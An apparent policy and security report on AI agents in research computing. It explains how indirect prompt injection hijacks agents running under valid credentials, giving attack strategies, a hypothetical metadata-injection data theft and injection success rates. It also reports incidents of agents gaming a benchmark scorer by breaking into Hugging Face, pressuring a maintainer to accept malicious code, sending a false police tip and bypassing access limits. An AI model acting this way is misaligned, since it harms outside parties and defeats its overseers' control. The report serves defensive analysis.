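# Security requirements for research programmes in which AI models act as collaborators

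## Research computing and the AI agents now working in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal that a person has set, repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Scientists now use agents to read data, write analysis code, submit computing jobs and choose measurements. The agent usually runs under the scientist's own account. A research programme that works this way needs rules about whose authority the agent uses, which tools it may call, and what data it may read or send elsewhere. It also needs ways to monitor the agent, stop it, reconstruct what it did and protect laboratory instruments from it. Computing centres set many such limits for human users long before agents existed. How well those limits suit an agent depends a good deal on how scientists share computers.

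### One job on a cluster

Research computing usually refers to the shared clusters, storage, networks and services that scientists use to run analyses and simulations. A cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that they can work on one problem together. Clusters range from a handful of nodes to tens of thousands.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a high-performance computing system into four zones, and an ordinary job depends on all of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-223 and intends it as a conceptual guide, not a checklist.

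Suppose a scientist wants to fit a model to a large set of X-ray images. She connects from her laptop to a login node, a shared machine in the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. The login node checks her password and, at many sites, a second factor such as a code from her phone. Once logged in, she edits files and tests her program on a small scale. She then writes a job script, a short text file specifying how many nodes she wants, for how long, and which commands to run on them, and submits it to the scheduler. The scheduler, often a program called Slurm, runs in the management zone, where ordinary users cannot log in. It keeps the job in a queue until enough nodes are free.

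The job then starts on compute nodes in the high-performance computing zone, under the scientist's user identity. Her program reads the images from a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that many processes can use them at once, and writes its results back there. This storage makes up the data storage zone. When the job finishes, she looks at the results from the login node or copies them home through a data transfer node, a machine that the site reserves for moving large files.

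Normally, nobody reviews a job before it runs. The scheduler compares the request with the limits on the user's account, but it cannot check whether the calculation is sensible or belongs to the project that pays for it.

### Permissions, and why they are loose

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. On a cluster, authorisation depends largely on file permissions. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate settings for whether the owner, the group's members and everyone else may read, change or run it. A new project usually gets its own group and directory, and a scientist who joins the project joins the group. When she starts a program, the operating system ordinarily gives it her identity and all her group memberships, regardless of which project the program is for.

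According to Guo and colleagues, file permissions and the operating system's enforcement are often the only boundary between users. This boundary is fairly weak. On a login node, users can see one another's commands and job submissions. Depending on the configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may give administrator rights on every machine in the system. Because the nodes themselves enforce the file permissions, a rogue machine that attaches to the file system controls all the data there.

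Scientists may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their work, and most sites spend money on computing power before security tools. A firewall that inspects all traffic can severely slow a transfer of many terabytes, so sites often put their data transfer nodes in a "Science DMZ", a separate part of the network with its own, lighter filtering. Compute nodes often read one another's memory directly, which is fast partly because it bypasses the operating system's kernel and its protections. Many sites do not back up user data by default because there is too much of it, so a mistaken deletion can be permanent.

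Scientists also download a lot of outside data and code, modify and recompile their own programs, and pass them between teams. One data-mining package that Guo and colleagues mention depends on 150 other pieces of software. Strict separation would hinder this work, and the loose arrangement is defensible as long as the users are identifiable people who could lose their accounts or their jobs for going through a colleague's files.

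### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own, so an ordinary program around it carries out such actions. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file, query a service or operate a device. The program carries out the call, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

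*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes a small example from April 2026. A researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run "MNIST training", a beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits, on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Claude Code wrote the training program and the job script, authenticated itself to the facility, transferred the files, submitted the job, monitored it until it finished, fetched the results and wrote a report. The whole sequence took under two minutes, including 14.3 seconds of training, and no person intervened.

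Although the science was trivial, this demonstration shows that an agent can now complete every step from login to result. It need not use a login node, because the facility also accepts jobs through a programming interface. In a more demanding demonstration at the same event, an agent moved a program called MATEY from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, to Polaris, got past six runtime errors and completed a training run, all in 55 minutes. The organisers also found that agents misread whether a job was running or had stalled, and Corley lists a reliable status report among the gaps to close.

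In the Polaris demonstration, Claude Code reached the facility through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for offering tools and data to agents. An MCP server is a program that provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. The server can be a short script on the researcher's own laptop and need not contain any AI. A server for a cluster might offer only three tools, for submitting, checking and cancelling jobs. The credentials the server uses determine what those tools can reach.

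Scientific facilities like this arrangement because agents can run software the facilities already trust. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 100 participants, most from eight US Energy Department facilities. One of its examples is APEXA, an Argonne system that analyses X-ray diffraction data by calling peer-reviewed programs through MCP.

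### A ladder of involvement

How much an agent can do without a person varies a great deal, and four rungs cover most of the range.

1. The model suggests code. A person reads it, copies it into a terminal and runs it.
2. The agent runs commands after approval. It proposes a step and waits. The workshop that Hellert and colleagues describe settled on a version of this, the "co-pilot": the agent may read by default, and a person must approve anything that writes or changes something.
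3. The agent submits jobs alone. It chooses the settings, reads the output and decides what to run next. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that take complex materials simulations from start to finish. Myshatyn (2025), in *Government Agents*, presented a Los Alamos agent that read papers on fusion, proposed a design for a fuel capsule and ran generated code on a supercomputer to test it.
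4. The agent steers experiments. It chooses the next measurement, and automated equipment carries it out.

Machines reached the highest level of autonomy in narrow fields well before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot system from the 2000s that held competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and then revised each hypothesis's probability. King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that choose and interpret experiments in a closed loop, which excludes a robot arm that repeats a fixed protocol.

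How independently an agent can act depends more on its permissions than on its model. The same model can go from suggesting code to submitting jobs if the user changes a setting.

One can also sort the work by how much damage a mistake would do. A working meeting on agents in the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme of AI for science, took this approach. Its recommendations appear in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of slides, with minimum controls for each level:

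| Level | Typical work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature search, data exploration, coding help | Log of actions, cost cap, list of allowed tools; human review optional |
| 2. Supervised workflow | Simulation campaign with known tools and an uncertain path | Review of the plan, checkpoints, saved state, approval for costly steps |
| 3. Validated repeatable workflow | Evaluation runs, data curation, repeated analysis | Fixed workflow and software versions, regression tests, signed outputs |
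| 4. Facility or safety-relevant | Instruments, scarce resources, regulated or physical systems | Deterministic protocol, least privilege, independent telemetry, kill switch |

The meeting's general advice is to use the lowest level that does the job and to move up only on evidence of reliability. It is odd, though, that least privilege (the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs) is named only at level 4. An agent that only explores data can still read every file its user can read, and a list of allowed tools does not prevent this if one of the tools opens files.

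### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the largest, or at least the best documented, test of these arrangements so far. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Energy Department, which owns 17 national laboratories, leads it. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The order, as quoted by Glenn Lockwood, calls for agents to "test new hypotheses" and "automate research workflows". The department goes further in its *Genesis Mission Models Team* fact sheet, promising a framework that turns models into "active collaborators".

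In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced 278 Genesis Mission awards involving 342 institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the portfolio had grown to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). More than 15 federal agencies now take part, and the Trump administration has announced more than $5 billion for the Mission (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

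Participants work through a common platform that connects AI models, scientific datasets and the laboratories' supercomputers. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) calls this platform the American Science Cloud. It offers tools that the department built for MCP, and users can connect their own, as CDO Magazine reports. People from partner institutions can log in through a single sign-on, but in May Corley still listed separate accounts at each facility as an obstacle to growth. The Mission has its own security rules, and one of its 21 original challenge topics is cybersecurity for AI-driven science.

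The number of agents at work is harder to determine, because the published figures count projects and institutions. Corley mentions more than 350 "cards", but a card describes a model or an agent and does not show that anyone is running it. In *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, Dille (2026) reported on 3 December that the department is already deploying agents across its laboratories, citing Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Mission.

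The people who run the facilities were more cautious at the start of the year. Hellert and colleagues call collaboration between people and agents "operational but narrowly scoped", and rate readiness at particle accelerators as low. Two of their three production examples, both from the Diamond Light Source in Britain, are not language-model agents. One recognises crystals in images, and the other is a statistical optimiser that cut the time needed to align a mirror from a day to about ten minutes.

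But the third rung has changed since the January 2026 workshop. By April, agents had submitted jobs on Frontier, on Polaris and at NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley. The fourth rung still consists mostly of funded plans. One of the October awards, MOAT-Core, funds a platform to run and design particle accelerators autonomously. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), the department is also putting $30 million over three years into four testbeds for robotics and autonomous science.

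### A researcher with three projects

The following hypothetical case will be used again later. A researcher belongs to projects A, B and C on one cluster. Project C holds restricted data, which its members may use on the cluster but may not send anywhere else. The researcher starts an agent from her own account and asks it to analyse A's data, submit any jobs the analysis needs, and request new measurements from an instrument where there is too little data.

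On an ordinary cluster, the agent runs as a process with her identity and her membership of all three groups, so it can read the directories of projects B and C as well as A. Each job it submits has the same access, and the scheduler charges the job to whichever of her projects the script specifies. Its requests for measurements enter the instrument's queue under her name. The restriction to project A exists only in the sentence she typed, which the agent's program passes to the model but not to the file system or the scheduler.

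Putting C on a separate system, as some sites do with health records, would have cost money and made joint work harder. Guo and colleagues expect that a single system may have to enforce several security policies at once.

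## Why valid credentials no longer show that an action was intended

The agent in the three-project example has access to far more than its task needs. This matters little while it follows only the researcher's request. But if a file in project A contains a sentence written to look like an instruction, the agent may carry it out, and the cluster will log the action as the researcher's own. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions while holding valid credentials is a hijacked agent. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most dangerous threat to clusters that run AI agents.

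Hijacking an agent differs from stealing an account, though the two are easy to confuse. In account theft, an outsider logs in with the researcher's password or key. The login may come from an unusual place, a second factor may stop it, and a new password ends the access. When a researcher's agent is hijacked, she has logged in herself from her usual machine and confirmed the login on her own phone. Changing her password does not remove the text that hijacked the agent from the file, and the next agent to read that text may follow it too.

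The prospect of losing a job deters some malicious insiders, who have legitimate access and mean harm, but it can't deter a researcher who means no harm and may never find out that their agent was hijacked. Malware is code that an attacker wrote or altered, so a scanner can search for it and an administrator can compare installed software with a clean copy. These checks can miss a hijacking because the agent's program and the model can both be exactly as their makers released them. The attacker may have contributed only a paragraph of English in a comment field, and the damaging commands are the ordinary ones for listing, reading and copying files.

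### Prompt injection

Attackers usually hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a particular victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

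Security researchers call this indirect injection, because the attacker never interacts directly with the model. In direct injection, the user types the instruction, usually to get round the developer's rules. Indirect injection is the greater risk for research programmes, because they know who their users are but often do not know who wrote their files.

Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. A model takes in the developer's rules, the researcher's request and the contents of every file it has read so far as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give text from tools less authority, but this training only produces a tendency, which unfamiliar wording can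 defeat.

Attackers can trick a model into using its valid credentials for actions its user did not intend. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a public competition by strategy. The most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to act. Another family of attacks described the whole task as a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. Nearly identical versions of that text worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

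Better training may not remove the problem entirely, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. If a researcher asks it to get a package running, and the package's README file lists the libraries to install first, the agent has to follow the file to do the task. Whether it should follow an instruction in a file depends on what the researcher wanted, and it cannot determine that from formatting alone.

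### The argument from identity

The case against relying on credentials has four steps:

1. A cluster decides what to allow mainly by checking who is acting.
2. What an agent does depends on what it reads as well as on what its user asked for.
3. A research agent has to read material that its user did not write.
4. So an action that the cluster permits, under valid credentials, may serve someone other than the user.

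The claim about clusters is the least controversial, since login, file permissions and scheduler limits all depend on the user's identity, not on her task. Newer "zero-trust" designs check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. But as Li and colleagues point out, existing versions concentrate on who is asking and in what context, and a hijacked agent can pass those checks every time.

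It is also hard to keep agents from reading outside material. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe researchers who delegate literature searches, coding, data processing and drafting to agents, and they list prompt injection among the eight main technical limitations of this approach. An agent that could not open other people's papers, data or tool output would be of little use for most of these tasks. Restricting it to vetted files would require someone to vet them, and cluster workflows generally accept shared data without checking it.

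The remaining claim, that agents take direction from what they read, is true to a degree. The best models now ignore most injected text, but models still follow some of it. The argument would fail if they always ignored it.

One could fairly object that agents change nothing, because valid credentials never showed that an action was intended. Scientists have always run code they had not read. The data-mining package with 150 dependencies runs with the researcher's full identity, as does a notebook from a colleague, and one malicious line in either could copy project C's files.

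A valid login was only ever evidence that the user intended an action, and agents make it weaker evidence, mainly because text can now do what previously took code. An image header or log file used to be dangerous only if it exploited a bug in the program that opened it, so a scientist could open a stranger's dataset with reasonable confidence. When an agent reads the same file, a sentence in it may be enough to make the agent use a valid login for something the scientist didn't intend.

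Code is also easier to control than injected text. A site can pin a package to one version, scan it, and ban it after an incident. Injected text has no fixed form. The hijacked agent works out the harmful commands itself and adapts them to the directories it finds, so the attacker does not have to specify how to locate project C's files, as they would in a malicious script.

Containers, separate accounts and restricted directories limit what a process can reach regardless of why it acts, so they work on agents as well as on untrusted code. A site that already isolates untrusted code therefore has less to change than one that relies on its users' good sense.

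### Four routes on a cluster

Li and colleagues assume a fairly modest attacker in their threat model, one who can put text somewhere an agent will read it and may be able to observe the timing and volume of network traffic. The attacker does not have administrator rights and has not broken into the scheduler or the model provider, so an ordinary account on a shared project could be enough.

Shared file systems are the most obvious route. The attacker writes text to a project directory, and the agent later reads it as if it were scientific data. The text might be in a log, a metadata field or the header of a FITS file, the standard image format in astronomy. Analysis software ignores comments, so the text need not cause an error.

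An attacker with no access to the project can still reach its agent through shared temporary storage. Schedulers often place jobs from different users on the same compute node, where all of them may be able to use a common temporary directory. An agent that looks there for its own intermediate files can also find text the attacker left. The attack depends on both jobs happening to run on the same node and on how the site is configured. A site can largely prevent it by giving each job its own nodes or a private temporary directory.

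A compromised tool, such as an MCP server or a downloaded add-on, can return correct results with hidden instructions attached, which puts those instructions directly into the agent's loop. The agent called the tool on purpose, so the call looks normal in a log.

An attacker who has already hijacked two agents, perhaps those of different users, can use them together to get data out unnoticed. One copies sensitive data to a shared location, and the other picks it up and sends it out through its own connection to a model provider. Each agent on its own seems to be doing ordinary work. This problem arguably belongs in a separate list, because the attacker still needs some other way to hijack the agents first.

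### A hijacking across three projects

Suppose a member of project A wants restricted data from project C, which he cannot access. He adds a passage, worded as a processing note, to the metadata of some images in A's shared directory. The researcher's agent reads the metadata to find the exposure settings and follows the note. It looks through the directories it can read, opens several of C's files and writes their contents to A's directory under a name that looks like ordinary output. The member of project A collects the file the next day.

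If the model runs at an outside company, the agent has broken C's rules even before he does so, because its program sends whatever it reads to the provider with the next request.

| Ordinary defence | What it checks | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Login and second factor | Whether the user is the account holder | Passes: she logged in herself |
| File permissions | Whether her account may read C and write to A | Passes: she belongs to both groups |
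| Scheduler limits | Whether the job fits her allocation | Passes: any job it submits is small |
| Network filtering and data loss prevention | Where outgoing traffic goes, and whether it contains recognisable sensitive data | Passes: the traffic is encrypted and goes to an approved provider |
| Behaviour analytics | Whether the account departs from its usual pattern | Probably passes: she often works in both projects |
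| Sandbox | Whether the process stays within a set boundary | Passes if the boundary is her whole account, fails if it is project A |

A sandbox around A would have stopped the theft without hindering the analysis, because the task needs A's files and nothing from C. Li and colleagues hold that sandboxing gives limited protection because a useful agent needs access to files, tools and the network, which seems too pessimistic for this case. The sandbox would not, however, have stopped the agent from damaging A's own results.

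Their experiment supports a middle position. They ran one scripted attack for each route against simple versions of the usual defences. Network data loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two of the four attacks, and analytics on individual agents detected none. AEGIS, their own monitoring system, which compares an agent's actions with limits set for its task, detected all four. Because the researchers tested only one attack per route and built the comparison systems themselves, the results are better evidence of what each defence misses than of how often it would succeed on a working cluster.

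### How often current models follow injected instructions

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company, together with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, an agent had a harmless task and the participant wrote one part of what the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give a final answer that hid that action.

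The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% against agents that called specialised tools and 2.5% against coding agents.

The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for a single-turn attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less. But the rates count only attacks in which the agent also hid the action, so they understate how often it took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about 16% of the time, and only about half of those cases also met the conditions on the final answer. Losing data harms a laboratory whether or not the agent hides it. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to hijack.

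All 13 models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the percentages are now less useful than two other findings. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that beat strong models also often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model a laboratory uses can therefore develop attacks on the model that is hardest to beat.

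Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event, with five rounds in 2026 up to August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also collects successful attacks into a benchmark, and developers report their scores in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 both appeared in early September and contain these results:

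| Model | Test and conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,804 recorded attacks, no safeguards specific to injection | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 recorded attacks, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacker, 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts at each, no injection probes | 56.87% of attempts, at least one success in 38 scenarios |
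| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same attacker, with injection probes on | 12.80% of attempts, at least one success in 36 scenarios |

Astra's benchmark scores are a large improvement over those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, although the automated attacker in that test belongs to the same family that OpenAI uses to train its models against injection.

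The adaptive test gave very different results for the same Claude model. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and had been trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and presents the result as a stress test. It also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, since a model that resists all of them may still fall to a new one. A stranger on the internet could hardly practise on the target scenarios as Shade did, but a user of the same cluster with the same agent and a copy of the project's files might come closer.

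The probes in the table are a separate safeguard that checks tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. They helped a good deal, but this attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

However, the successful attacks behind the 56.87% all came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can answer in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's filters flag a request as possibly concerning cyberattacks. This happened to about 64% of requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. The newer model may therefore be very robust, but a laboratory that chooses it for that reason cannot be sure which model will read its files. The older model also handled about half of the coding runs in the benchmark of recorded attacks.

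Both companies' figures are a few months old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on all its injection tests. That is a modest claim, because the stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning on in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Claude Fable 5.1 in November.

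Studies of other models have reached similar conclusions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several leading open-weight models and four versions of Gemini without their external protections. The strongest automated attackers could hijack even the most robust of these models. The benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) classified an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised across a range of undefended models. No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so a researcher cannot rely on her agent to warn her that a file contains an attack.

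The worst figures are for small models that a group can run on its own hardware. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers hid instructions in synthetic technical documents and gave them to five models. Three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, all at least a generation old, followed the instructions in 84% to 90% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. A local model keeps project C's data away from an outside provider, which is a good reason to use one, but if the model is small, the agent may be much easier to hijack. The researcher may have to weigh the two risks against each other.

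None of these tests took place on a research cluster, and their rates do not give the share of agents that attackers will hijack in a year. That share also depends on how many hostile files are in circulation, which nobody seems to have counted. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside inputs a day, but this is true only if enough of those inputs are hostile. If an attacker planted 1,000 files, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real figure could be much lower, because the attempts are unlikely to be independent. A model that ignores a passage once will often ignore it again. If file permissions restrict project C's data to C's group, and the agent's process is not in that group, planting more files brings the attacker no closer to the data,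 whichever model reads them.

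## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when every file it reads is harmless. Suppose the researcher with three projects finds one morning that her agent deleted project B's directory overnight while working on project A. This could have happened in several ways even though nobody had planted an instruction for the agent to follow.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as using the wrong path when it cleared its own temporary files. It may have worked around a restriction by deleting B's files to free space, because A had used up her storage quota and her next job would not start. Or it may have done something that nobody asked for and that didn't help A's analysis, such as removing data that looked out of date.

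An agent makes a mistake when it gets a step of its task wrong. It uses a workaround when it pursues its task by getting past a limit that somebody set, or would have set if they had thought of it. It takes an unrequested action when it pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Anthropic calls a strong form of unrequested action "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

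Among the ways an agent can exceed its task, workarounds are the hardest to tell apart from good work. The agent that moved MATEY to Polaris was impressive because it persisted through errors, but the same persistence would have been a problem if one of those errors had been a refused permission.

### Controls that ignore the motive

In all three versions of the deletion, the file system receives a delete command from a process with the researcher's identity, so it cannot distinguish them. A measure aimed at one cause does not address the others. A clearer instruction prevents some mistakes but does little to stop an agent that understands a limit and exceeds it. Scanning files for prompt injection does not help here, because there is none to find.

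If the agent's process cannot write to B's directory, the command fails in every version, just as it would for a hijacked agent. A nightly snapshot of the directory is similarly useful because an administrator can restore the files without knowing why they were lost.

After an incident, the agent's motive affects the repair. A mistake may call for a safer clean-up script, a workaround may call for a larger quota, and an unrequested action may call for a different model. But establishing the motive takes time, and in several incidents in 2026 people still disputed it long after the agents had stopped.

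### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the largest of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI, and most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from one internal package repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate, and they found one another through it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700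 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents broke into another company, apparently mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get round that check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

This was mostly a workaround, but some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Nobody had given them the goal of helping other agents, so this looks more like an unrequested action. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began joined in anyway.

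The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. METR did not assess the damage because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise. The counts are approximate because METR's three investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

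Several safeguards were missing. The network did not isolate the agents from one another or from the outside world. Working Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the internet, where an agent found them; a credential that expired quickly or opened only one resource would have been much less useful to it. Detection was also slow. OpenAI has since said that agents in training had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and that a model first gained administrator rights over the package repository on 26 June, eleven days before the ExploitGym runs started. Acting on either sign at the time could have closed the route before the attack.

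### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs.

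Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools, so no boundary failed in this case. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but it was not detected until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of that alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

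A faulty prompt explains part of the behaviour, because it led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside its task.

To try to find out why, AISI's researchers then replayed the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

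So it is unclear whether the agent misjudged what was real or knew and carried on. The second finding also counts against the simple safeguard of asking the agent whether an action would do harm and letting it proceed if it says no, because an agent can give the right answer and still attack. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

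An agent can also exceed its task because people set up its environment incorrectly. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Testing the connection before the first run would have caught the error without requiring anyone to predict what the models might do.

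### Agents on public websites

Some agents broke into the wrong target during security exercises, which is perhaps unsurprising because these exercises ask an agent to break into something. Other incidents arose from tasks much closer to research.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner had put behind an access token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier security incidents.

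One of the forms went to a local police department. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 offered information about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Reaching data behind a fee is plainly a workaround, but the false tip is harder to classify. The model could have mistaken a live form for a practice one, or it could have done something that nobody wanted from it.

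Nothing limited what the agent could send. A connection that let it read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip without affecting most literature and data searches. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A research programme that needs outside papers and datasets can rarely do that.

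Outsiders uncovered the other set of incidents. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a Portuguese web archive that agents had been using to fetch pages. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests for data from a US Department of Education website. The requests match a benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, so the agents had probably been asked only to look up a statistic. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's normal filters.

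In May and June, agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attacks. Cable and colleagues had traced similar activity to OpenAI, but they do not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to the company.

The harm was slight. Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information, and the Department of Education observed no effect on its services. The Canadian government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

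The researchers did not tell the Department of Education about the attempted hack until 25 September, more than three months after it happened. Whoever ran the agents either did not notice 200,000 requests for one statistic or did not act on them. A cap on requests per task would have ended the run early, whatever the agents were trying to do.

### How much of this applies to a chemistry or climate agent

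Nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often a laboratory's own agent will attack somebody, because AISI set a hacking task, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and in some runs made the task look impossible. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

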